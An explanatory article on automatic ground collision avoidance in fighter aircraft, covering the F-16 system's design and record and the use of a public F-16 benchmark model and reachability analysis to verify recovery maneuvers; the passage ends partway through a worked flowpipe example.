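# Verifying automated aircraft maneuvers such as ground collision avoidance

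## What automatic ground collision avoidance does

An automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) is software that predicts an imminent crash into terrain, takes control from the pilot, recovers the aircraft and hands control back. The U.S. Air Force began installing it on F-16 fighters in 2014, and the F-22 and F-35 now carry it too. Few machines take control from a trained operator who may be fully conscious, and Auto GCAS does so at the last moment before impact, when there is no room to correct a wrong maneuver. Engineers have therefore adopted ground collision avoidance as a test case for checking in advance whether an automated maneuver will work from every situation in which it might start.

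### Why pilots fly working aircraft into the ground

Controlled flight into terrain is a crash in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground, the sea or an obstacle with no sign of having lost control. The U.S. Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) attributes roughly half of all F-16 losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to collisions with the ground. Some of these crashes begin with an ordinary lapse, such as a pilot concentrating on a target and not noticing that the aircraft is getting too low. Others have physiological causes that pilots cannot prevent by being careful.

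In a hard turn, a pilot's body and blood weigh several times what they weigh on the runway, a multiple measured in g. At high g, blood drains from the head toward the legs. The pilot's vision narrows, goes gray, then black, and then the pilot faints. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025), the faint lasts 12 seconds on average, and the pilot needs another 15 to recover. A fighter can hit the ground well within that time. Fighter Sweep, an aviation site, described a student pilot who lost control of an F-16 at about 17,000 feet, when the jet was about 15 seconds from the ground. The automatic recovery began at 8,760 feet and 652 knots.

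Spatial disorientation is the other physiological cause. When cloud or darkness hides the horizon, the inner ear doesn't reliably sense which way is up, and a pilot can feel level while the aircraft is upside down and diving. The pilot is awake but, even when flying carefully, may steer in the wrong direction.

Warning systems help with lapses of attention, but they do little for an unconscious pilot, and they help a disoriented pilot only if he or she believes the warning over his or her own senses. *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)* (Trombetta, 2016) traces the decision to automate the recovery to 2003, when the U.S. Secretary of Defense ordered a 50 percent cut in fatal aircraft mishaps. The safety council that followed concluded that training could not reduce this kind of crash any further, and that any further reduction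 required a technical solution.

### The F-16 recovery, step by step

The system gets the aircraft's position, speed and attitude from satellite and inertial navigation. It locates the ground using a digital terrain database stored on board, essentially a grid of ground heights. It does not need a sensor to scan the terrain ahead, so the database and the position estimate must both be right.

Auto GCAS then predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery now. This choice of path is the most important idea in the design. A simple alarm would instead check whether the aircraft's current path meets the ground. Auto GCAS continuously compares the predicted recovery with the terrain around and ahead of the aircraft. As long as the recovery clears the terrain with room to spare, the software does nothing, even if the aircraft is pointing straight at a hillside.

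When the predicted recovery only just clears a set buffer above the ground, the software takes control. On the F-16 it always flies the same maneuver, which *Optimal Recovery Trajectories for Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto GCAS)* (Suplisson, 2015) describes as a pre-planned roll to wings level followed by a 5-g pull-up. The roll comes first because lift acts at right angles to the wings. At 60 degrees of bank only half of it points upward, and in an inverted aircraft a hard pull steepens the dive. The software returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

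A rough calculation gives the scale. Treat the aircraft as a point moving at constant speed V, diving at an angle γ below the horizon and pulling n times its weight in lift. It then follows an arc of radius V²/(g(n − 1)), approximately, and the height it loses before it flies level is

Δh ≈ V²(1 − cos γ) / (g(n − 1)).

An aircraft flying at 200 meters per second (about 390 knots) in a 30-degree dive loses about 137 meters of height in a 5-g pull-up, which takes under three seconds. It also descends 100 meters for every second it spends rolling upright or waiting for the controls to respond. An error of half a second in the predicted roll time therefore changes the height lost by about 50 meters, more than a third of the loss in the pull-up, and the trigger has to allow for that error.

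### Late enough, and not too late

The designers of automatic ground collision avoidance ranked three requirements: first do no harm, then do not impede the pilot, and last avoid collisions. Altunkaya and Özkol (2025), in *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions*, break "do no harm" into three conditions: the recovery must not injure the pilot or overstress the airframe, must not put the aircraft into uncontrollable flight, and must leave the pilot able to intervene. The ranking makes sense because nearly all flying time involves no impending crash, and software that could wrongly take control during that time would endanger every pilot flying with it, including the great majority who would never need it.

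Not impeding the pilot is harder to define. Fighter pilots deliberately dive at the ground to strafe or drop bombs, and they pull out late. A nuisance activation is an automatic recovery that begins when the pilot would have avoided the ground anyway. It spoils the attack and makes pilots distrust the system. Triggering the recovery earlier makes a crash less likely but nuisance activations more frequent.

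Engineers resolve the conflict as far as possible by requiring the recovery to be both timely and aggressive. Altunkaya and Özkol define a recovery as timely if the smallest gap between aircraft and terrain during the maneuver equals the buffer, so that the aircraft reaches the buffer's edge without entering it. They define it as aggressive if at least one control input, such as the commanded pitch rate, stays at its permitted limit from the start of the recovery until the point of closest approach. A pilot who had waited that long would have had to fly much the same maneuver, and so has little reason to object to the automatic one.

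This definition makes the system harder to prove safe, because a timely recovery has no slack beyond the buffer. Engineers usually gain confidence in a system's safety by adding margin, but here every added meter makes nuisance activations more likely. Whether the maneuver works therefore depends on how the aircraft actually rolls and pulls up, to within a fraction of a second.

### Aircraft that cannot pull 5 g

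The single fixed maneuver suits a fighter because a fighter climbs well enough to go over almost any terrain it can avoid at all. In the calculation above, a transport, tanker or bomber limited to 2 g would lose about 550 meters, four times as much as the fighter, and would take more than ten seconds to level out. Its system would have to trigger far earlier, often when the crew could still turn away along a valley. In steep country, a straight-ahead climb might also fail where a turn would succeed.

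Suplisson's method computes the best escape for each situation, including sideways maneuvers, using optimal control, a branch of mathematics that finds the control inputs that minimize or maximize some quantity. She formulated the problem in two ways. In the first, the computer looks for the path that gets as far from the terrain as possible, and the recovery starts when that distance has shrunk to the buffer. In the second, it looks for the path that clears the buffer with the least control effort, and the recovery starts when that effort has grown to the aggressive level. For a simplified two-dimensional case, she showed that both formulations give the same path and control at the moment of triggering. She extended the least-effort version to three dimensions because it ran faster. Compared with a design that used five pre-planned maneuvers, it either needed less control effort or could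 trigger later.

Trombetta reported that optimal escape paths still took too long to compute in flight, so he tested choosing from a small set of paths, which takes less computation. His algorithm models the aircraft as a moving point, continuously predicts three or five escape paths, and checks each against the terrain map. It waits until every path is predicted to hit the ground, then flies the one with the longest time to impact. The prediction includes a time margin so that this path still has room to succeed. Adding a path to the set can delay the maneuver but never trigger it earlier, which reduces nuisance activations.

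With a team at the U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School, Trombetta flew both versions on a modified Learjet against simulated terrain. He concluded that three paths can be enough, provided that all three include a climb. Based on the flights, he also recommended that the system keep evaluating the terrain after the maneuver begins and control the flight path angle more precisely, since an aircraft that climbs less steeply than predicted passes closer to the ground. Having several paths to choose from also adds work for a verifier, who must examine each path and the logic that chooses among them.

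### The operating record

The retrofit of the F-16 Block 40 and 50 fleets began in September 2014. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the system saved two pilots within four months, the first of them in a steep strafing dive. By early 2018 it had saved six aircraft and seven lives, and by July 2020, according to AFRL, 10 aircraft and 11 pilots. An undated AFRL fact sheet, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. The Aviationist cites a 2022 Air Force count of 12 F-16s and three F-22s saved, and the Air Force named spatial disorientation as the most common reason for the dives. Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with the Air Force and NASA, credits it with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*.

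The counts differ partly because of their dates and partly because deciding what qualifies as a save takes judgment. The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022) gives an example from the F-22: of three activations between 2016 and 2021, the manufacturer considered one a definite save, while the Air Force Safety Center counted all three. Classifying an activation as a save or a nuisance requires judging whether the pilot would otherwise have crashed, which flight recorders can't show directly because they record only what the aircraft did. Still, nobody disputes that the system has saved a substantial number of people, and even the lowest of these counts would justify it.

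The F-35 received the system in 2019. Fitting it to older F-16s has taken longer, because Auto GCAS works through digital flight controls and the early jets have analog ones. In January 2026, Taiwan lost an F-16V, an upgraded jet of the older type, at sea. The aircraft did not have the system, although Taiwan had been seeking it since a fatal crash in 2018. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) describes integration as the obstacle, since the conversion involves wiring, a hybrid flight control computer and new software, and had not been done before. The United States released new flight control software for joint testing in July 2026, according to 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026), and tests were still under way in October.

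The U.S. Navy later developed its own system, the Automatic Terrain Awareness and Warning System (ATAWS), for the older F/A-18A–D Hornets. It warns the pilot first and, if there is no response, levels the wings and then pulls up. These jets have manual throttles, so the software can move the control surfaces but cannot add or cut power. Briggs (2026) reports in *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet* that the test program included 64 flights, 16 of them solely to check whether the system would activate when it should not. Testers saw minor anomalies, but none required a design change.

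The newer F/A-18E/F Super Hornet and EA-18G Growler had only a warning system, and Congress had pressed the Navy since 2018 to go further. In October 2024 a Growler hit terrain near Mount Rainier, killing both crew members. Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* (2025) quotes budget documents in which the Navy concedes that automatic ground collision avoidance could have prevented multiple fatal F/A-18 mishaps over two decades. The Navy decided in September 2026 to install it on both types, as Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reported.

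At least one crash of an F-16 carrying the system is well documented. On May 6, 2023, a jet took off from Osan Air Base in South Korea into rain and thick cloud, and 11 seconds later it lost part of its electrical power. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* (2024), investigators found that in less than 30 seconds the inertial navigation system, the pilot's horizon display and Auto GCAS itself had begun to fail. The main and backup horizon instruments then disagreed. The pilot became disoriented, came out of the cloud too low and too steep to recover, and ejected safely at 710 feet. The U.S. Air Force accident report names the power loss and the weather as the two causes. Auto GCAS is meant to protect disoriented pilots, but the fault that disoriented this one also disabled the system.

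### What a proof would add

Such a system is awkward to test. In 2018, Defense Daily quoted the Navy's Super Hornet program manager on the expense of testing: "how do you test that you didn't fly into the ground". Test pilots can fly against imaginary terrain at a safe height, as Trombetta's team did, and engineers can run thousands of simulations. Verification researchers would add a different kind of evidence, which they describe with a few terms of their own.

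The state of an aircraft is the list of numbers that determines how it will move next, such as its speed, angles, rates of rotation and altitude. The closed loop is the controller and the aircraft acting on each other. The controller moves the tail, the aircraft responds, and the response changes what the controller does a moment later, so analysis has to treat them as one system. The Taiwanese case illustrates this, since the same recovery logic on an aircraft with different flight controls makes a different closed loop and needs its own evidence.

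A specification is the exact statement to be checked, such as "from any of these starting states, altitude stays above zero for 15 seconds". The design priorities need specifications too. "Do no harm" might become a limit on g and on the angle between wing and airflow throughout the recovery. A ban on nuisance activations is the hardest to specify because it depends on what a pilot would have done, so the usual substitute is the definition of timely and aggressive recovery.

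Testing means running the system, in the air or in simulation, from particular starting states and checking each run against the specification. One failed run shows that the specification is false, but a successful run shows only that the specification held in that run. If a state has ten components and a tester tries ten values of each, there are ten billion combinations, and the states between those values remain untested. Formal verification tries to prove mathematically, usually with a computer carrying out most of the proof, that the specification holds for every allowed starting state of a model. A verification method is sound if it never declares an unsafe model safe. A method that never declared any model safe would be sound, so the difficulty is in building a sound method that can still confirm the safety of a model as complicated as that of an aircraft.

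The F-16's count of saves is a poor measure of reliability because it doesn't show how many times the system was needed. The development flights are better evidence. Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic fly-ups with no failures over 103 flights, which ended in 2010. If those fly-ups had been random draws from the situations pilots get into, the result would support a failure rate below about 1 in 560, with 95 percent confidence. But engineers choose test points within limits that keep the test crew alive, and an unconscious pilot's dive may not resemble any of them.

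Simulation can cover more cases than an operating record and can reveal rare failures. Altunkaya and Özkol tested their own design, which relies on a mathematical safety argument instead of predicted paths, in 850 simulated F-16 dives with random starting conditions. It recovered the aircraft in 849 of them, so the remaining dive must have fallen outside the argument's assumptions. The 99.88 percent success rate does not identify the states from which recovery fails, or whether they cluster in a part of the flight envelope that a pilot could enter. A proof would show that recovery succeeds from every state in a stated set, and engineers could repeat it whenever the software changed instead of waiting years for a new operating record.

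A proof about the recovery maneuver would not have saved the jet at Osan, because any such proof assumes that the flight computer has power and that the navigation data are correct. It also assumes that the mathematical model moves as the aircraft does, which can be checked only in flight. The Hornet testers checked it, and by Briggs's account the aircraft's performance at the 177 test points they flew matched or exceeded the model's. Such comparisons are hard to make outside the military programs because little of the work on fielded systems is open. Academic researchers have mostly studied a public F-16 model with simplified recovery logic, released as a benchmark in 2018.

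## The F-16 model used to test verification methods

Verification research on aircraft long relied on simple models of motion. Many studies treated the aircraft as a point mass, which has position, speed and direction but no detailed rotation or aerodynamics. Others assumed Dubins paths, which consist of straight lines and arcs of a fixed radius. Both leave out how quickly an aircraft rolls and builds up g, which a late recovery depends on. *Verification Challenges in F-16 Ground Collision Avoidance and Other Automated Maneuvers* (Heidlauf, Collins and colleagues, 2018) offered a more realistic alternative, with MATLAB and Python code that simulates an F-16 in three dimensions. It also provided starting states and pass-fail specifications for other researchers to prove or refute.

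Three of the four authors worked at AFRL, and the fourth, Stanley Bak, worked at the company Safe Sky Analytics. They note that their recovery logic is not connected to the code or methodology of the real Auto GCAS. A proof about the benchmark would therefore show only that a verification method can handle a problem of roughly realistic size and structure, and would not certify any aircraft in service.

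The model's equations come from a standard textbook by Stevens and Lewis. According to Pine Tree Labs' *Subsonic F-16*, the aerodynamic data come from NASA wind-tunnel tests of scale models at subsonic speeds in the 1970s. These data remain among the most complete public data on any high-performance military aircraft.

### The aircraft as 16 numbers

The state of the model has 16 components. Thirteen describe the aircraft and its engine, and three belong to the controller.

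| Group | Components |
|---|---|
| Motion through the air | airspeed, angle of attack, angle of sideslip |
| Orientation | roll, pitch and yaw angles |
| Rotation | roll, pitch and yaw rates |
| Position | distance north, distance east, altitude |
| Engine | power level, which lags behind the throttle |
| Controller memory | three integrators |

The angle of attack is the angle at which the airflow meets the aircraft from below, and sideslip is the corresponding sideways angle. Lift, and therefore g, depends mainly on airspeed and angle of attack.

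Each component has a differential equation that gives its rate of change from the current state and the controls. The equation for the pitch rate Q, with the constants from a University of Illinois copy of the Python code, *Adaptation of F16 model*, is approximately

dQ/dt = 0.96·P·R − 0.003·R + 0.018·(R² − P²) + 0.061·q̄·Cm

P and R are the roll and yaw rates, q̄ is the dynamic pressure (half the air density times the airspeed squared), and Cm is a coefficient for how strongly the air pushes the nose up or down. The first term, which a point mass doesn't have, means that an aircraft that rolls and yaws at once also starts to pitch. The last term contains the aerodynamics, because Cm depends on the angle of attack, elevator angle and pitch rate.

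### Two layers of control

An F-16 pilot's stick sends requests to a computer, which works out how to deflect the elevator, ailerons and rudder. The benchmark copies this arrangement with a fast controller, called the inner loop, that moves the surfaces, and slower logic, called the outer loop, that directs the maneuver. The outer loop sends three requests: upward g, roll rate, and the sum of sideways acceleration and yaw rate, which normal maneuvers hold at zero. It also sets the throttle, bypassing the inner loop.

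The inner loop consists of two linear-quadratic regulators. Such a regulator sets each control surface to a weighted sum of the deviations from a reference condition. A standard calculation finds the weights that best trade off deviation against control effort, provided that the aircraft behaves linearly. Heidlauf and colleagues linearized their model around one steady flight condition, which in the Illinois copy is 502 feet per second at 1,000 feet. Near that condition, up-and-down motion and sideways motion hardly affect each other, so one regulator handles the elevator and the other the ailerons and rudder. The elevator rule in the code, in degrees, is

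elevator = −0.75 + 156.9·Δα + 31.0·Q + 38.7·I

Δα is the deviation of the angle of attack from its reference value, in radians, and Q is in radians per second. I is an integrator, a running total of actual g minus requested g. If the outer loop suddenly requests 5 g, I initially falls by 5 per second, which alone would drive the elevator to its 25-degree limit in an eighth of a second if the aircraft did not respond. The integrators remove lasting errors. They also belong in the state because two aircraft in identical motion will later move differently if their integrators have different values.

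The benchmark omits gain scheduling, the usual practice of computing controller weights for many flight conditions and interpolating between them, so its controller responds less well far from its reference condition. The model also has no actuators, so each control surface moves to its new angle instantly, faster than on a real aircraft. The paper suggests adding actuator and sensor models later.

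The outer loop makes the benchmark a hybrid system, one that moves continuously and also switches between modes. Each mode has its own rule for the requests, and a guard is the condition on the state that triggers a switch. The recovery begins with a short delay, then rolls the aircraft until the wings are level, pulls 5 g until the nose is above the horizon, and hands control back. "Wings level" is the guard between rolling and pulling, and "nose above the horizon" is the guard that ends the pull. According to kandi's *AeroBenchVVPython*, a software catalog's copy of the project description, the system is hybrid only in that its equations change abruptly, and its state never jumps.

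Guards make proofs harder because a range of starting states can reach them at different times. An aircraft that starts with level wings begins to pull as soon as the delay ends, while one that starts at 45 degrees of bank is still rolling. A method that follows all the starting states together must then follow two modes at once. The condition a guard tests also matters. At 540 feet per second, this model needs an angle of attack of about 16 degrees to produce 5 g, so it is still descending at about 16 degrees when its nose reaches the horizon. If the guard ends the pull there, the aircraft is losing some 150 feet every second as control returns to a pilot who may be unconscious. A guard on the direction of flight would avoid this.

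The fielded system, by contrast, keeps pulling until the aircraft is clear of the terrain. The benchmark has flat ground at altitude zero, and it has no trigger because every run begins with the recovery already under way. Its outer loop is easy to replace. The code that Sayan Mitra adapted at Illinois contains one that flies between waypoints, moving on to the next when the current one is less than 250 feet away. In *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*, Dawson and Fan (2023) used a neural network with about 1,800 parameters to control a simulated F-16's ground collision avoidance.

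### Why the equations are hard to analyze

The F-16's designers made the airframe slightly unstable so that it would be more maneuverable, and without active control a small disturbance grows. In the code's wind-tunnel data, with the elevator centered, the pitching-moment coefficient Cm rises from −0.020 at an angle of attack of −5 degrees to +0.010 at 15 degrees, so the air pushes the nose up harder as it rises. An analysis of the airframe alone would therefore find small uncertainties growing without limit, which is another reason to analyze the closed loop. The controller also cannot oppose the nose's motion any further once the elevator reaches 25 degrees.

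The aerodynamic forces come from measurements, which the benchmark represents in two ways. The Stevens version stores them in look-up tables and interpolates between the entries. The pitching table has an entry for every 5 degrees of angle of attack and every 12 degrees of elevator, which makes 44 cells, and the slope changes abruptly at the edge of each cell. A pull from 2 to 16 degrees crosses three edges in angle of attack alone. Many analysis methods assume smooth equations, so each edge acts as another guard for them.

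The Morelli version replaces the main tables with polynomials fitted to the same kind of data. The polynomials are smooth, but they contain powers up to the fifth and products of several variables, so a small range of inputs can give a wide range of possible outputs. The fit is valid only for angles of attack between −10 and 45 degrees and sideslip within 30 degrees. The Illinois copy includes code to keep the inputs within those ranges, but it is inactive. The specifications therefore need to limit these angles, because the simulated forces are meaningless outside those ranges.

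The two versions also describe somewhat different aircraft. The Morelli polynomials already include damping, the air's resistance to rotation, but the Illinois copy adds the damping from the look-up table too. For pitch at zero angle of attack, the two damping coefficients are −5.19 and −5.23, so the simulated aircraft resists pitching about twice as strongly as the data imply. The table also introduces abrupt changes of slope into the version that was supposed to be smooth. A proof about one version does not apply to the other. The simulation uses the Morelli version by default.

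The engine model also changes abruptly. Heidlauf and colleagues place the afterburner threshold at 70 percent throttle, while the formula in the Illinois copy changes slope at 77 percent. The power level, which runs from 0 to 100, then follows the throttle at a rate that depends on the power level itself. At full throttle it rises by 10 units per second just below 50 and by 250 units per second just above it. The atmosphere model also changes abruptly. In the code, air temperature, which determines the speed of sound, falls steadily with altitude up to 35,000 feet and is constant above that.

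Changing between frames of reference brings in trigonometry. The forces are simplest to calculate relative to the aircraft, but the specification concerns height above the ground. With U, V and W as the forward, sideways and downward parts of the velocity as seen from the aircraft, the altitude changes at the rate

U·sin θ − V·sin φ·cos θ − W·cos φ·cos θ

where θ is the pitch angle and φ the roll angle. The equations for the roll and yaw angles also divide by cos θ, which is zero when the nose points straight down. The aircraft does nothing unusual at that moment. Its roll and yaw angles simply stop being distinct, much as longitude loses its meaning at the North Pole. A simulation usually steps past the exact point, but a method that calculates with whole ranges of pitch would have to divide by a range that includes zero.

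### Three tiers of problems

The easy tier covers only the engine and has two variables, airspeed and power level, with everything else fixed. The outer loop sets the throttle in proportion to the difference between desired and actual speed. The specification requires the aircraft to be within 5 percent of the desired speed within 60 seconds. The eight cases range from a single starting speed at 10,000 feet to a set of altitudes from 5,000 to 30,000 feet and speeds from 1,000 to 2,000 feet per second. The authors warn that even in this tier, sampling is probably not enough for a guarantee, because the model is nonlinear.

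Some of these cases are mathematical exercises that have little to do with flying. One uses a speed of 2,200 feet per second at 20,000 feet, about Mach 2.1. The thrust tables end at Mach 1, and beyond that the code extrapolates linearly from the end of the table.

The medium tier has seven variables: airspeed, angle of attack, pitch angle, pitch rate, altitude, power level and the g integrator. The aircraft flies straight with its wings level while the outer loop steers it to a chosen altitude. The main specification requires g to stay between −2 and 9. Beyond those limits the airframe may need a long inspection, and strong negative g pushes blood into the pilot's brain and eyes. Because the negative limit is much tighter, F-16 pilots who want to descend quickly prefer to roll upside down and pull. An altitude controller that only pushes the nose down can break the limit when the target is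 far below. In one simulated run, g drops below −2 after half a second. The harder cases in this tier also vary the starting angle of attack and pitch rate.

The hard tier covers ground collision avoidance with all 16 variables. The altitude must stay at or above zero, and other limits keep the state within the range where the model is valid. The first 16 cases repeat the earlier tiers with the full model. The remaining cases start from a dive at 3,600 feet and 540 feet per second, with 45 degrees of bank and the nose 72 degrees below the horizon, and then widen the range of possibilities.

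| Case | What varies |
|---|---|
| 3Q | starting altitude from 3,600 to 3,700 feet; center of gravity by 5% |
| 3R | as 3Q, and starting roll from 0 to 45 degrees |
| 3S | as 3R, and starting pitch from −108 to −72 degrees |
| 3T | as 3S, with the center of gravity varying by 25% |
| 3U | center of gravity by 5%; all six aerodynamic coefficients by 40% |
| 3V | 3U combined with 3R |
| 3W | 3U combined with 3S |
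| 3X | all six coefficients by 40% |
| 3Y | all six coefficients by 45% |
| 3Z | the three coefficients for rotation by 55% |

The variations in the model itself represent quantities that engineers cannot know exactly, such as the effect of a particular load of weapons. The center of gravity normally sits 35 percent of the way along the wing's average chord (its front-to-back width). The chord is 11.3 feet, so varying the 35 percent figure by a quarter of its value moves the center of gravity about a foot forward or backward. Moving it backward makes the airframe less stable. In the Morelli version of the Illinois copy, the pitch equation includes the term for this shift twice, so changing the center of gravity there has double the intended effect.

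A 40 percent error in the coefficients is much more severe. If the wing produces only 60 percent of the expected lift, the aircraft needs an angle of attack of about 28 degrees to reach 5 g, compared with 16 degrees in the standard model. Each unknown coefficient also acts like an extra state variable that never changes, so Case 3W adds seven unknown constants to the 16 variables.

The authors present these cases as open questions and do not claim that all of them are safe. When a tool fails to prove a case safe, the case may be unsafe. Later researchers have had to find out whether it was, both by computing all trajectories and by searching for crashes.

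### A recovery worked by hand

A point-mass calculation gives a sense of how much room the hard cases leave. Suppose that the aircraft moves at constant speed V, that its wings are level, and that its lift is n times its weight. Let γ be the dive angle, measured downward from the horizon. Lift bends the path upward and gravity bends it down, so that

V·dγ/dt = −g·(n − cos γ)

Meanwhile the aircraft loses height at the rate V·sin γ. Dividing the second rate by the first gives the height lost for each bit of dive angle removed, and adding this up from the starting angle to level flight gives

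altitude lost = (V²/g)·ln((n − cos γ)/(n − 1))

For V = 540 feet per second, V²/g is about 9,060 feet. With γ = 72 degrees and n = 5, the logarithm is 0.159 and the loss is about 1,440 feet. The constant-radius approximation used for shallower dives gives about 1,570 feet, which is too high because in a steep dive most of the aircraft's weight acts along the flight path, so little of it opposes the pull.

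The pull-up takes about five seconds. Starting from 3,600 feet, the aircraft has about 2,160 feet left over. It descends at 514 feet per second before the pull, so it has about four seconds for the initial delay, the roll and the build-up of g. A patent in RPX's *Aircraft ground collision avoidance and autorecovery systems device* uses the same idea to trigger a recovery. A flight computer calculates how much altitude a recovery from the current state would lose, and uses that to set the altitude at which the recovery must begin.

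The formula leaves out several effects. Some make the true loss larger than the estimate, which is the unsafe direction.

| Effect left out | Consequence | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft speeds up as it dives | longer pull-up, less time before it | unsafe |
| Delay, roll and g build-up take time | they use up the four seconds | unsafe |
| The wing may not reach or hold 5 g | a wider arc | unsafe |
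| The pull may stop before the path is level | descent continues | unsafe |
| The aircraft travels slightly below where its nose points, at about 73 degrees | about 45 feet more | unsafe |
| Drag rises sharply in a hard pull | lower speed, tighter arc | safe |
| The wings still lift during the delay | the dive grows slightly shallower | safe |
| The code measures g from zero in level flight | a request for 5 produces 6 in the formula's terms, and the loss falls to about 1,170 feet | safe |

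Of these, the increase in speed matters most. In the extreme case, thrust cancels drag throughout and the aircraft turns all the height it loses into speed. The altitude lost in the pull-up is then (V²/2g)·(r² − 1), where r = (n − cos γ)/(n − 1), which gives 1,700 feet for the same numbers. The aircraft also gains speed before the pull begins, and including both effects reduces the allowance from about four seconds to two and a half. Drag in a hard pull would reduce the speed gain, so the true allowance is probably between the two.

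The waypoint controller in the Illinois code requests a roll rate proportional to the remaining bank, minus a correction for the current roll rate. If the aircraft followed those requests exactly, it would take about 4.4 seconds to roll from 45 degrees of bank to 5. A recovery needs a much more aggressive roll. In flight tests of the real system, a pilot overrode the autopilot for 0.3 seconds during a high-g recovery, and the aircraft lost hundreds of additional feet of altitude, according to a flight report reproduced in *F-16 Reference*. The designers then locked the pilot out of roll and yaw during the maneuver, though the pilot could still add pitch or switch the system off.

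The same formula shows how severe case 3S is. A pitch angle of −108 degrees puts the nose 18 degrees past straight down, and a roll angle of zero in this notation then means the aircraft is on its back. If the recovery logic treats that as wings level and pulls, the nose must swing through 108 degrees, passing through the vertical, where the equations divide by zero. At constant speed the aircraft loses about 2,570 feet, which leaves two seconds for everything else. If thrust cancels drag, almost no time is left. The point-mass calculation cannot settle whether the aircraft avoids the ground in the full model, because that depends on effects it omits.

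### The recoverable set

The recoverable set consists of the states from which a given recovery maneuver still avoids the ground. It belongs to a particular maneuver as well as a particular aircraft, since a better maneuver would rescue states that this one loses. For the point mass it has a simple form. If the delay, roll and g build-up together take t seconds, a state is recoverable when

altitude ≥ V·t·sin γ + (V²/g)·ln((n − cos γ)/(n − 1))

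With t = 3 seconds, the dive in the example is recoverable from about 2,990 feet or higher. The boundary of the set gives the lowest safe altitude for each speed and dive angle.

Heidlauf and colleagues also posed the challenge of finding this boundary as a function of all 16 state variables of the full model. In flight, the recovery could then start when the state reaches the boundary. With flat ground and no wind, the distances north and east and the heading do not affect whether the aircraft crashes. That leaves twelve variables besides altitude, including the three integrators. Trying ten values of each would mean a trillion combinations, and each would need several simulated dives to find the lowest safe altitude.

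An approximation of the set of recoverable states must lie entirely inside the true set, because if it included unrecoverable states, the aircraft would wait too long in those states. The approximation must also come close to the true set's edge everywhere, because a set that is too small causes nuisance activations, though not crashes. If the center of gravity and the aerodynamic coefficients are uncertain, the approximation must lie inside the true set for every possible combination of their values.

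Proving one of the benchmark's cases would show that one box of starting states lies inside the recoverable set. A verifier could cover more of the set by proving the same for many boxes, and the number needed would depend on how large a box the method can handle in one proof.

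## Reachable sets and how they are computed

To prove that a box of starting states is safe, a verifier has to account for every state that the aircraft could reach from it. Those states make up the reachable set. As Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021), in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, define it, the reachable set at time t is

Reach(t) = { ξ(t, x₀, w) : x₀ in X₀, w(s) in W for all s from 0 to t }

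The model starts in state x₀ and reaches state ξ(t, x₀, w) at time t under a disturbance w, such as a gust. The reachable set at time t contains these states for every x₀ in the set of starting states X₀ and every w that varies within the limits W. Proving a recovery safe requires the union of these sets over the whole time span, because an aircraft that is above the ground at second 5 and at second 6 could have dipped below it in between.

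### Why simulations don't add up to a reachable set

A thousand simulated recoveries plotted together can look like a solid band, but the states between the curves remain untested. Chen and Sankaranarayanan's *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems* describes simulations of a small hybrid system with three variables and four modes from 5,000 random starting states. One of the modes appeared in only six runs. A tester who stopped after 500 runs would have missed that mode more often than not. The paper also describes more realistic systems in which nearly 100 million random simulations exposed no safety violation, although a more exhaustive method found one quite easily.

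Computers can calculate the exact reachable set only in rare cases, so verification tools compute an over-approximation, a set certain to contain it. If the over-approximation for a dive contains no state at or below altitude zero, neither does the true reachable set, which proves that no trajectory of the model hits the ground.

A computed set that reaches the ground does not prove that the modeled aircraft can crash. If the lowest real trajectory clears the ground by 300 feet and the over-approximation extends 400 feet too far down, the tool computes a lowest altitude of −100 feet. It could compute the same number for a model that really crashes. Chen and Sankaranarayanan show both outcomes for an automated insulin pump with two different settings. With one setting, the computed set proved that the patient's blood glucose stays below 260 mg/dL for 24 hours. With the other, the tool could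 not prove this, so it remained unknown whether the patient's blood glucose would exceed the limit.

An engineer in that position can tighten the computation, for example by dividing the starting box into smaller ones, or look for a crash in simulation. An under-approximation, a set that lies entirely inside the reachable set, would also show that a crash is possible if it touched the ground, but Althoff and colleagues note that over-approximations are more common in practice.

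### One step of a flowpipe

A flowpipe is a chain of over-approximations, each covering a short interval of time. The point-mass dive from the F-16 model is simple enough to show how a tool builds one. The aircraft flies at 540 feet per second with its wings level and generates lift equal to five times its weight, so its dive angle γ changes at the rate −(g/V)·(5 − cos γ) and its altitude falls at the rate V·sin γ. The starting dive angle can be anywhere from 70 to 74 degrees, and the starting altitude from 3,600 to 3,700 feet. These two ranges form a box that matches the starting set exactly. The time step is a tenth of a second.

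The tool must next bound the motion during the step. This is circular because the dive angle changes at a rate that depends on the angle, so the tool guesses a range for the angle and checks it. If the angle stays between 68 and 74 degrees, it falls at 15.80 to 16.14 degrees per second, so after a tenth of a second it has fallen by at most 1.61 degrees, to no less than 68.39. This is inside the guessed range, so a standard theorem about differential equations guarantees that no trajectory leaves the range during the step. A guess of 69 to 74 degrees would have failed the check.

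Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov (2005), in *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs*, trace this approach to Ramon Moore's work in the 1960s. Current tools still rely on it. JuliaReach, for example, tries an error bound, checks that it is self-confirming in this way, and enlarges the bound or shortens the time step if the check fails (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*).

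While the angle is within the guessed range, the altitude falls at 501 to 519 feet per second, so it stays between 3,548 and 3,700 feet during the whole step. The first segment of the flowpipe is the box with these altitudes and with angles of 68 to 74 degrees. The tool checks whether this box touches the ground.

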